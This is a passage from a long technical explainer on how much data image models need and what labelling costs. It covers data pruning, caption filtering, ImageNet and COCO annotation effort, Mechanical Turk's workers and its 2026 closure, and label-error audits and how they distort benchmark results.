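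To predict the effect, they trained a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's. The easier the records were to tell apart, the worse a model trained on the candidate's records tended to do at the target hospital. The correlation was weak (−0.30, which explains about 9% of the variation), but simple comparisons of age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation.

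At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC of a simple linear model from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. In a similar test at another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals. This supports the view that more flexible models are better at using mixed data. They can learn a separate rule for each source, while a simple model has to fit one rule to all of them. But to do this they must recognise the source, which also makes it possible for them to rely on false cues.

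### Redundant images and what happens when they go

New data can also do little because they repeat what the model has already learned. If so, a team should be able to discard many examples without making the model worse, a practice called data pruning. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, ranked examples from easy to hard and studied which to keep. In their simplest model, a straight boundary separates two classes, with easy examples far from it and hard ones close to it. In ImageNet's black swan category, the images ranked easy are near-copies of one another and those ranked hard are outliers.

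Whether to keep the easy or the hard examples depends on how much data there is to start with. Keeping the hard ones works better when data is plentiful, because the easy ones soon become redundant while the hard ones show exactly where the boundary lies. If data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy ones, since the hard ones give fine detail before the model has learned the general shape. Sorscher and colleagues derived this for the simple model and then saw the same switch with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

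Their theory also predicts that error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, instead of as a power law. This requires an almost perfect ranking and keeping a smaller and smaller share of the pool as it grows. If the boundary used for the ranking is 20 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 46% of a very large pool brings no further benefit.

The gain on ImageNet was modest: training on the best-chosen 80% of the images gave about the same top-5 accuracy as training on all of them. Removing a random fifth would raise top-5 error by about 12% in relative terms, based on the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured, so careful selection avoids roughly that increase. Most of the ranking methods that worked on small datasets did poorly on ImageNet. All of them also made the categories more unequal in size, and Sorscher and colleagues had to correct for this to maintain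 accuracy.

Much more of the training data could be pruned without hurting performance when the model was already pre-trained. A vision transformer pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet did as well after fine-tuning on a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

The saving for a buyer may be smaller than it looks, because someone has to collect the full pool before selecting from it. Most ranking methods also need a label for every image, so they save training time but not labelling. Sorscher and colleagues therefore devised a ranking that needs no labels. It groups similar images using a self-supervised network and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. On ImageNet, this matched the best label-based method as long as at least 70 to 80% of the images were kept.

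Later work has narrowed the conditions under which pruning helps. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that most methods of this kind do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, add label quality to the theory. They compared small and large datasets with good and poor labels. Using all the data was best in three of the four cases, and keeping only a few hard examples was best when the dataset was large and the labels were good.

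One ImageNet experiment used the same network to label the images and to rank them by difficulty. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. A weak network probably mislabels many of the hard images, so a training set made of them would be full of mistakes.

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves a more extreme result for linear classifiers. With N inputs and far more than N examples, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. The exponent of the error curve then rises from 0.5 to 1. But the proof assumes correct labels and a perfect ranking of examples by difficulty. The 0.5 exponent is also typical of training with squared error, so some of the gain may come from making up for a weakness of that method. There is no comparable proof for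 deep networks.

Sometimes a smaller training set does better even when its images are chosen without ranking them. In the clearest case, training on a random 1.5% of the satellite collection gave better results than training on all of it. Barseghyan and colleagues found the same advantage with other model sizes and another self-supervised method, which counts against the idea that a larger model always makes use of the extra images. But part of the apparent harm depended on how they tested the network. The gap shrank from about 3 percentage points to 0.8 when they trained a simple classifier on the network's outputs instead of matching images to their nearest neighbours.

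### Rare concepts

A large collection can have more examples than it needs of common subjects and still have too few of rare ones. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects named in standard tests, appear in five web collections of image-text pairs. They counted a pair only if a caption search and image-tagging software both found the concept. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models trained on the collections.

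For image classification models, accuracy on a concept rose with the logarithm of the number of training examples of that concept. For instance, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points, the next ten points take another 9,000 examples. The trend remained without the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also held for models trained only on generated images.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in each of the four collections compared, although different teams had built them in different ways, so a new crawl of the web is likely to have the same gaps. If a concept appears 100 times in 400 million pairs, raising the count to 1,000 by general crawling would take about 4 billion pairs in total, while a team that searched for the concept directly would need only 900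 more pairs.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment in which researchers add images of one concept and retrain the model. Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. Many are narrow categories, such as one bird species among many similar ones.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the worm snake. Forty models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. More data can also narrow the gap, as Wang and colleagues found for rare languages, but changing the mix of data may be cheaper.

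### Filtering images from the web

Many captions on the web do not describe their pictures. A filter can score how well each caption fits its image and keep only the best pairs. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested a filter that keeps about a tenth of a pool of 128 million pairs. After training on 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, networks given the filtered set were 7.5 percentage points more accurate on average over 18 tasks than those given the whole pool. Once training went beyond about 450 million pairs, again counting repeats, the whole pool gave better results.

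Repetition explains the reversal. By that point a network trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with fewer than four times for the full pool. The paper describes the falling value of repeated data with an exponent that shrinks:

b(k) = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where k is the number of times the network has already seen the data and τ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent. The fitted value of b for new data was 0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If τ were 4, the exponent of the best tenth would fall to 0.09 after four viewings. Unseen pairs of lower quality would then be worth more than another pass over the best ones.

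The right filter therefore depends on the computing budget. According to the fitted curves for ImageNet accuracy, keeping the top 10% of pairs worked best up to about 100 million pairs seen in training, 20% up to about 350 million, and 30% beyond that. These thresholds are for a pool of 128 million pairs and may not hold for larger ones. A larger pool also provides many more mismatched images and captions to compare, so its data may stay useful through more repetition.

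A filter tested only in short runs will look better than it would in long ones. For example, Siméoni and colleagues' comparison of selected and raw images was too short to show which would give better results after many repeats.

Longer training can favour either the larger or the smaller dataset. On ImageNet, Barseghyan and colleagues found that a random half of the images beat the full set by 0.9 points after 20 million image presentations but was well behind after 100 million. On video frames from head-mounted cameras, the full set was best at 50 million presentations and a random 6% was best at 100 million. A team therefore has to compare datasets at or near the amount of training it plans to use.

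### Signs that new data are not helping

The most direct way to check whether new data helps is to train the model with and without it, then score both versions on images from the place where people will use the model. Training each version several times shows how much the score varies by chance. If the difference between the versions is smaller than that variation, there is no evidence of a gain. Before blaming the data, the team should also retune the training settings and check that the network is large enough and has trained long enough to benefit.

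A network's average score can stay nearly stable at a new hospital even when it misses almost every case of one condition. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) took networks trained at one hospital and tested them at others. For one network at one new hospital, average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but the share of patients with fluid in the lungs that it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still generally scored these patients higher than patients without the condition, but almost none of their scores reached the threshold for reporting it. Resetting the threshold on local images may fix this more cheaply than collecting more training data.

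Scoring each patient group separately can reveal other losses. In the study by Shen and colleagues, accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75% to 50% at the hospital where adding three similar sources raised AUC, although the groups were small enough for chance to explain the drop.

When the data come from several sources, a table of label counts by source is an easy first check. Schuler and Schuler encourage everyone who publishes pooled data to include one. If one source has most of the positive cases, the next step is to test whether a classifier can identify an image's source. If it can, that alone does not prove that pooling did harm, because the networks of Compton and colleagues could tell hospitals apart even when adding the second hospital's data had helped. A stronger warning sign is a model that scores well on pooled images but much worse within each source.

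A dataset contains redundant images if training on a random half of it gives the same score as training on all of it for the same number of steps. More images of that kind are then unlikely to help with that amount of training. If the remaining errors are concentrated in a few categories, the team can check how many of the new examples belong to those categories. If their totals barely grew, the team does not yet know whether more data would help there.

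## What it took to build the large image datasets

ImageNet's builders first planned to have students check its photographs. Fei-Fei and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, give their original estimate of the work. They expected about 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images per category and three checks per image, at a speed of two images a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds

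That is 19 years for one person working day and night, or 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred full-time students would have needed ten months.

The team then considered using software for part of the labelling. They objected that a machine-labelled dataset can be no better than the best algorithms of its day, which would make it a poor tool for training better ones.

The third attempt used crowdsourcing, which splits a job into small paid tasks that many people do online. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled images for the project through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. If the work had taken as long as first estimated, each worker would have averaged about three and a half hours.

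### Searching for photographs and voting on them

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings from general to specific, for example from "mammal" through "dog" to "husky".

The ImageNet team searched for each category's names on several search engines, which a poster by the team lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images, so the team added more queries. For the whippet, a small greyhound-like dog, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

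Only about 10% of image search results matched the category searched for, so a pool of 10,000 candidates would contain about 1,000 good images, enough to meet the team's target of 500 to 1,000 per category. At that rate, three checks per candidate add up to about 30 checks for every image kept.

Workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the category and picked the ones that contained an example of it. The team encouraged them to include images with cluttered scenes or partly hidden objects to keep the collection varied.

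People make mistakes and disagree, so several workers judged each image. Some categories needed more votes than others. For each category, the team first collected at least ten votes on every image in a random sample. From these votes they estimated how likely an image was to be correct after any given combination of answers:

| Votes so far | Chance that the image shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
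|---|---|---|
| 1 no | 7% | 23% |
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

Voting on the remaining images continued until each reached a set level of confidence. If that level were 95%, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat". In some categories no image won a majority, usually because the idea was hard to show in a picture.

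To test the result, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check images from 80 categories across every level of the hierarchy. On average, 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the competition's test images themselves and found five errors, so again about 99.7% were correct. Later audits of the labels found much higher error rates.

ImageNet had 3.2 million images when Deng and colleagues described it, and they hoped to reach about 50 million within two years. By August 2014 it had 14.2 million.

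An online game, the ESP game, also provided free labels at the time. Two players looked at the same image and tried to type matching words before time ran out. Deng and colleagues point out that hurried players tend to type general words, such as "bird" rather than "sparrow". A word like "bank" also leaves it unclear whether the picture shows a riverside or a financial institution. Yes-or-no votes on a defined category avoid both problems, but the voters have to be paid.

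### How a hierarchy of categories saves questions

Sun and colleagues estimated a cost of $10 million, assuming a separate one-cent question about every category in every image. They put the cost of ImageNet at about $100,000, because its builders used shortcuts such as a hierarchy of categories. At one cent per question, that pays for ten questions about each of a million images.

In an ideal hierarchy, each question rules out half of the remaining categories. If an image shows exactly one of 1,000 objects, identifying it then takes ten questions, since 2^10 is 1,024. But real photographs often show several objects, and real categories do not divide into neat halves.

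Russakovsky and colleagues used a hierarchy of questions to label ImageNet's object detection set, which needed a yes or no for each of 200 categories in every fully labelled image. Asking about each category separately would have required 80 million answers for 400,000 images. Workers instead began with broad questions, such as whether the image contained an animal. A "no" ruled out every kind of animal, while a "yes" led to narrower questions, such as whether there was a mammal and then whether there was a cat.

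Suppose there are 1,000 categories in ten groups, and each group has ten subgroups of ten categories. Asking about each category separately takes 1,000 questions per photograph. The hierarchy reduces this to 30 for a photograph of a single object: ten about the groups, ten about the subgroups of the right group, and ten about the categories in the right subgroup. A photograph with none of the objects takes ten questions, and one with three objects from different groups takes 70.

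Asking broad questions first saves work, but a wrong "no" removes every category below that question. A wrong "yes" only leads to a few unnecessary questions. If workers overlooked 5% of objects at each of three levels, the dataset would miss about 14% of them. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore wrote the questions by hand and preferred general ones with clear answers, asking about mammals, for example, rather than animals that can climb trees. Writing a good hierarchy took them several rounds and a surprising amount of time.

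The single labels in the 1,000-category set come from a different shortcut. Each candidate image came from a search for one category, so workers only had to answer a question about that category. This saved 999 questions per image, but it is also why a photograph of a strawberry and an apple can end up with only one label.

More recently, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, repeated the crowdsourced labelling of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They mixed each category's photographs with three times as many new ones from Flickr and showed workers 48 images at a time. With one worker per image, this cost $24,000. They estimated that ten workers per image, which they describe as the original practice, would have cost $240,000, or about 19 cents per ImageNet photograph.

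The cheaper version would have produced a different dataset, because the workers picked 86.7% of the original images again and passed over about 170,000. Some of those were borderline cases or were mislabelled to begin with, so careless work doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Naming, finding and outlining objects in COCO

A dataset for object detection or segmentation needs much more work per image, because people have to mark where each object is. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports how long each step took for 328,000 photographs containing 2.5 million objects in 91 categories.

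"Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context" aimed to collect photographs of ordinary, crowded scenes. A search for "dog" mostly finds pictures of one large dog in the centre, so the researchers searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" and got more varied photographs, often with other objects in them too.

In the first step, workers went through 11 groups of categories for each photograph. When they saw an object from a group, they dragged the icon for its category onto one example. Eight workers labelled each photograph, and a category counted as present if any of them had marked it. This step took about 20,000 hours.

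ImageNet required a convincing majority, while COCO accepted a single vote. This makes sense because later steps in COCO could remove an object that was not there, but nobody would go back to look for a category that every worker had missed. When Han and colleagues repeated COCO's category labelling with one worker per photograph, the workers found only 61.9% of the categories present on average. If eight such workers made mistakes independently, they would all miss the same category less than one time in a thousand (0.381^8 is about 0.0004). In practice they would miss more, because the same small or hidden objects are hard for everyone.

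In the second step, eight workers per photograph placed a cross on each object of the categories found. That took about 10,000 hours.

Tracing the outlines was by far the slowest step, at more than 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. To save money, only one worker traced each object. Most workers drew rough outlines at first, so Lin and colleagues required them to pass a training task for each category, and only about one in three passed. Three to five other workers then judged each outline. The team discarded outlines that weren't good enough and put those objects back in the queue.

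The three steps add up to about 85,000 hours, or more than 42 years of full-time work, not counting the training tasks and the final checks.

### How long each type of label takes

Published labelling times often cover only part of the job. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* allows 7 seconds to draw a bounding box and 1 second to tag an image with a category.

Both figures in that 2018 paper are assumptions based on earlier work, and the time for the box does not include finding the object. For COCO, *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) adds 28.8 seconds per object for naming the categories and 14.4 seconds for locating the object, which includes the time of all eight workers. With these steps included, a box takes 50 seconds instead of 7 and an outline takes 122 seconds instead of 79, so an outline takes 2.4 times as long as a box instead of 11 times.

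*Fluid Annotation* (Andriluka, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2018) puts the average time to label everything in an image, including background such as grass and road, at 19 minutes for COCO and 1.5 hours for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. COCO has 7.7 objects per image, and outlining them at 80 seconds each takes about 10 minutes. The background takes another 3 minutes, and naming and locating the objects accounts for the rest.

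| Type of label | Time for one | Hours for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no check of an image (ImageNet's planning figure) | 0.5 seconds | 14 |
| Category tag for an image | 1 second | 28 |
| Bounding box, drawing only | 7 seconds | 190 |
| Bounding box, with naming and locating | 50 seconds | 1,400 |
| COCO outline, drawing only | 79 seconds | 2,200 |
| COCO outline, with naming and locating | 122 seconds | 3,400 |
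| Everything in a COCO image | 19 minutes | 32,000 |
| Everything in a Cityscapes image | 1.5 hours | 150,000 |

Quality checks add to these times. When Russakovsky and colleagues collected ImageNet's boxes, one worker drew a box, a second checked that it fitted tightly, and a third checked whether any object still lacked one. They chose this over having several people draw the same box because checking is much quicker than drawing. In a test on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate and 97.9% of the images had a box around every object.

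The differences in labelling time help explain why early datasets with outlined objects, such as LabelMe and Lotus Hill, were small. When ImageNet had 3.2 million images, LabelMe had about 30,000 and Lotus Hill had about 50,000.

Medical labels can be expensive even when each one is quick, because specialists make them. Suppose one radiologist takes a minute to read a scan and a second takes another minute to check it. Labelling 100,000 scans would then take about 3,300 hours, roughly as long as drawing 100,000 COCO outlines. But a company can teach many people to trace a dog, while few are qualified to diagnose a scan, and their time costs far more. Tools that speed up outlining would not reduce the time needed for diagnosis.

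### The price of halving the error

These times can be combined with the error curves to estimate how much labelling time a given reduction in error would take. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error on ImageNet, which means that halving the error takes 9.4 times the data. A team that has trained a model on 1 million images would need about 8.4 million more to halve its error.

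ImageNet's planning figures imply 15 seconds of work for each image kept with a class label, since each one requires checking ten candidates three times at half a second per check. The table compares this with the time needed to label everything in a COCO image.

| Task | Time per image | Hours for 8.4 million images | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | 15 seconds | 35,000 | 18 |
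| All objects and background | 19 minutes | 2.7 million | 1,330 |

The estimate in the second row holds only if a segmentation model would improve at the same rate as the ImageNet classifiers, which is uncertain. If its exponent were smaller, the team would need even more images.

At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the labour would cost about $250,000 for the class labels and $19 million for the full outlines. The first figure is probably too low, since 8.4 million class labels would cost $1.6 million at the price Han and colleagues estimated for ten votes per image. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of votes. Han and colleagues also paid more per check, about half a cent if their $24,000 covered the Flickr images too, while half a second at the minimum wage costs a tenth of a cent. Half a second per image was probably optimistic, because workers also have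 to read the definition and submit each page. Higher wages and platform fees may account for some of the gap.

The next halving would be far more expensive, requiring another 79 million images and, at the same price, about $15 million. Both budgets also assume that the error has no floor and that the curve continues well beyond the sizes Hestness and colleagues tested.

Finding the photographs could be harder than paying for the labels. A dataset of 9.4 million images in 1,000 categories needs 9,400 images per category. ImageNet's searches produced a little over 10,000 candidates per category, of which only about 1,000 would have been correct. At that rate, the team would need to find roughly 94,000 candidates for each category, and about a fifth of ImageNet's categories had very few images even after the original searches. Pictures from a new source might make up the shortfall, but the error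 curve might not hold for them.

### Who did the labelling, and for what pay

Amazon's documentation gives a total of more than 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon did not disclose how many were still active near the end of the service.

Krista Pawloski began tagging photographs with keywords on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2008, while on maternity leave, and later did the work full time. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, a 2026 article in the magazine In These Times, she describes finding brick kilns in satellite images to help track child labour, and moderation work that exposed workers to hundreds of disturbing pictures. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that she joined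 in 2015 because an illness required her to work from home. She says the platform attracted single parents, carers and people with disabilities, who needed flexible hours and had few other options.

Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew Research Center study in which more than half of the workers made less than $7.25 an hour. The figure covers all kinds of tasks, not just image labelling.

The price per label does not show how much a worker earns in a day. Han and colleagues paid about 12 cents per photograph to have one worker repeat the first step of COCO, which took each worker about 27 seconds per photograph in the original project. At that speed, 12 cents per photograph is about $16 an hour, if all of it reached the worker. But workers could also lose unpaid hours to disputes over payment or to tasks that took much longer than advertised.

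The client could also refuse to pay. According to Amazon's help pages, the client alone decided whether to approve a task and had 30 days to do so. Pawloski writes that clients could reject finished work without consequences. Kauffman describes mass rejections, and account suspensions that she blames on faulty algorithms. Workers who shared an internet address, such as members of one family, could also lose their accounts. An organiser told Computer Weekly that a suspension was usually final.

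Workers set up their own ways to deal with this. Turkopticon began in 2008 as a student project for rating clients and grew into a worker-led organisation with more than half a million reviews. Pawloski reports that it helped over 1,000 people overturn mistaken suspensions in recent years. She and Kauffman were organisers there, so they would have heard more from workers with problems than from satisfied ones. The Next Web reports that Pawloski has also described the work as a meaningful source of income with flexible hours.

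### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. News that the platform would close entirely followed on August 25. Kauffman writes that only some workers saw the notice on the site, that most of the workers she met heard about the closure from one another, and that Amazon's email arrived two days later. The platform closed on September 30.

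The only reason Amazon gave was an assessment of its services. Pawloski told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years, as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competitors.

According to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), clients had until October 30 to approve finished work and pay bonuses, and transaction records remain available until January 28, 2027. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for labelling training data. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* says existing customers can keep using the tool, which also supports labelling by outside vendors or a company's own staff. Amazon no longer accepts new customers for it and plans no new features.

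Much of the work had already moved from Mechanical Turk to other companies. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that recruit people to train AI models, and Pawloski adds Outlier, Appen and Telus. Universities that recruited study participants through Mechanical Turk have had to switch too. William & Mary's *Amazon MTurk Closure*, for example, tells researchers to update their study plans and allows them to use Prolific. These companies supply people for many kinds of work, so the amount of image labelling each one does can't be inferred from its growth.

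The Next Web reports that the newer companies sell labelling by selected workers and experts, while Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents each. The old prices per label may therefore mislead teams planning a dataset now. The hours spent labelling are a better starting point, because a team can multiply them by current wages.

Teams also need to know whether people are doing the labelling. The Next Web cites Swiss research from 2023 in which as many as 46% of the platform's workers relied on AI models to do their tasks. Voting depends on workers making different mistakes. If three workers give the same photograph to the same model, their three votes may be little more reliable than one, and the labels may be no more accurate than the model.

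The EU's Platform Work Directive gives member states until December 2026 to adopt national rules on employment status and management by algorithm. It covers platforms for small online tasks, but comes too late for people who worked on Mechanical Turk.

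## Audits of label errors and their effect on measured progress

ImageNet's builders checked samples of their labels and found about 99.7% correct. Researchers usually test models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, because the labels of the official test set are not public. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues relabelled these images from scratch and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They found that 33.3% of the images had several valid labels and that 3.8%, which are included in the 12%, showed no object from any of the 1,000 categories.

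Part of the gap between 0.3% and 12% comes from differences in the task people were given. ImageNet's original workers judged each image against a single category, and a label can look right to someone who hasn't seen a better one from the same list. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) includes the examples of a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill".

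### How the annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, who were not experts in fine-grained subjects such as wildlife. They divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to keep them all in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images, consulted reference sites and wrote a definition of each category. Some category names did not fit their images. "Tiger cat", for example, contained striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

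The annotator then drew a box around each object and named it. Software suggested five boxes and 20 likely categories, with example pictures. These suggestions helped people notice objects but may also have swayed some decisions. To check consistency, the team gave the same images to several annotators without telling them.

Volkov and colleagues had to revise their labelling guidelines midway. Annotators were first told to label every object they could find, but they began finding objects only a few dozen pixels across, which they could recognise only by zooming in and using the rest of the scene. The labels therefore depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited labelling to objects that stand out at first glance. Annotators also asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun and a reflection as the real thing, and the team added tags for such cases. Images labelled before these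 changes needed a second check, which was still under way when the paper appeared. The team expects only minor corrections.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that some labels will be hard to settle. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 625 of the categories, then examined the images whose new labels did not include the original one. GPT-4o's answer conflicted with the new labels for about half of these images. Annotators then reviewed the old label, the new labels and the answers of two models, shown in random order without their sources. They accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disputed cases, either alone or alongside an earlier label.

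When a disputed image had a single new label, the annotators rejected that label 50.6% of the time. These images were unusually difficult, so the rate does not apply to the whole dataset, but it makes the 12% figure less certain. GPT-4o was not a safe replacement for people either. In 31% to 48% of the disputed cases, depending on the type of image, the annotators kept at least part of their own labelling and added nothing from the model.

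### Which models gained

The table gives top-1 accuracy on the images that show at least one listed object. With the new labels, a guess counts as correct if it matches any valid label.

| Model | How it learned | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet's training labels | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | image-text pairs | 85.8% | 88.4% |
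| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% |

Supervised models, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 percentage points, while multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and answer in words, gained 5 to 6 points. The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7, so more than a quarter of the original gap came from the labels and the single-answer scoring.

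The supervised models gained so little because they had already learned many of the dataset's mistakes. The results of Kisel and colleagues imply that, excluding images with no listed object, EVA-02 repeated the original label on about 60% of the images where that label was wrong. It lost credit for these answers under the new labels but gained about as much on other images.

These models also learned which of several valid labels the original labelling procedure tended to choose. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model picking a valid label at random would match the original label about 30% of the time for these photographs. Two of the strongest models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time. Some of the progress on ImageNet therefore came from guessing the expected label better, which is of no use outside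 the test.

### Earlier audits

Beyer and colleagues kept the original label wherever a set of models all agreed with it. They sent the other 24,889 validation images to five raters each, who judged up to eight candidate labels at a time. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

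Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten test sets of images, text and sound. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% on MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% on QuickDraw (quick sketches), and ImageNet's was 5.8%.

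Experts then examined ImageNet photographs that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. That estimate includes photographs whose label was correct but incomplete. Without those, the experts' counts give roughly 9%, which is much closer to Volkov and colleagues' result.

Estimates of how many images have several valid labels vary for similar reasons. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists audits that found rates from about 15% to over 21%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to their early practice of labelling everything.

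Bounding boxes can be wrong in more ways than category names. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a set of street scenes, were missing or badly placed. Automatic error finders missed up to 66% of these mistakes. A missing box is especially hard to find because someone has to search the whole picture for it. Until the box is added, a model that correctly detects the pedestrian is marked wrong.

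### Wrong test labels create a false floor

Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong and a model's true error is r. If the mistakes are random and there are many categories, the model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the label. It then loses every mislabelled image, plus a share r of the others:

measured error = e + (1 − e) × r

The false floor is therefore e. The table applies the formula to a made-up classifier with a true exponent of 0.5, tested on images, 10% of which are mislabelled.

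| Training images | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 28% |
| 400,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 1.6 million | 5% | 14.5% |
| 6.4 million | 2.5% | 12.3% |

The last step halves the true error but lowers the measured error by only about 16%. An engineer who fitted a pure power law to each step would get exponents of 0.28, 0.19 and 0.12, and might decide that more images were no longer worth buying. Correcting the test labels would show that the classifier was still improving as fast as before.

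Real label errors are not random, so a model's measured error can fall below this floor. Of the validation images that show a listed object, 8.6% had a wrong original label, and EVA-02's error on the new labels is also 8.6%. The formula predicts a measured error of 16.5% on the original labels, but the actual error was 8.7%. This is partly because mislabelled images tend to be hard, so EVA-02's own mistakes fall largely on the same images, and partly because it often repeats the wrong label. A falling error on a flawed test can therefore mean that a model is reproducing more of the wrong labels.

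Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models before and after correcting the labels. The overall ranking hardly changed. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers concluded that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more closely. The comparison may exaggerate this effect, because an image entered the mislabelled set only if workers preferred a label suggested by a ResNet-50, which gave similar networks an advantage.

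### Wrong training labels raise the number of examples needed

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images with a fixed number of random labels added for every correct one, then tested them on clean labels. With 100 random labels per correct one, a network still classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. With ten, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

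Training with more random labels required a much larger training set. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. That raised the total from 22,000 labels to 510,000, about 23 times as many.

A formula for two categories explains why the cost rises so steeply. According to *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), if a share η of the labels is flipped at random, D examples are worth about

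D × (1 − 2η)²

correctly labelled ones. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the useful signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2η. The random variation stays about the same, and averaging it out takes a number of examples that grows with the square. With 10% of labels wrong, 100,000 examples are worth 64,000. With 30% wrong, they are worth 16,000.

The formula comes from theoretical limits on error, not from measurements on photographs, but it fits the MNIST result well. If one label in 1 + α is certainly correct and the rest are random, the factor 1 − 2η becomes 1/(1 + α). Raising α from 10 to 50 should then require (51/11)², or about 21.5, times as many labels, close to the factor of 23 that Rolnick and colleagues found.

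Random noise in the training labels delays learning but need not set a lower limit on error. *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024) reports that adding this noise raised the error in every case tested, but with the largest amount of data it made almost no difference on MNIST or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The harm persisted or grew with longer training and larger networks, so a team with noisy labels has more reason to stop training early.

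However, adding more labels of the same kind does not correct consistent mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The network still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong label, but it did much worse when a wrong label was equally common.

### More images or more votes

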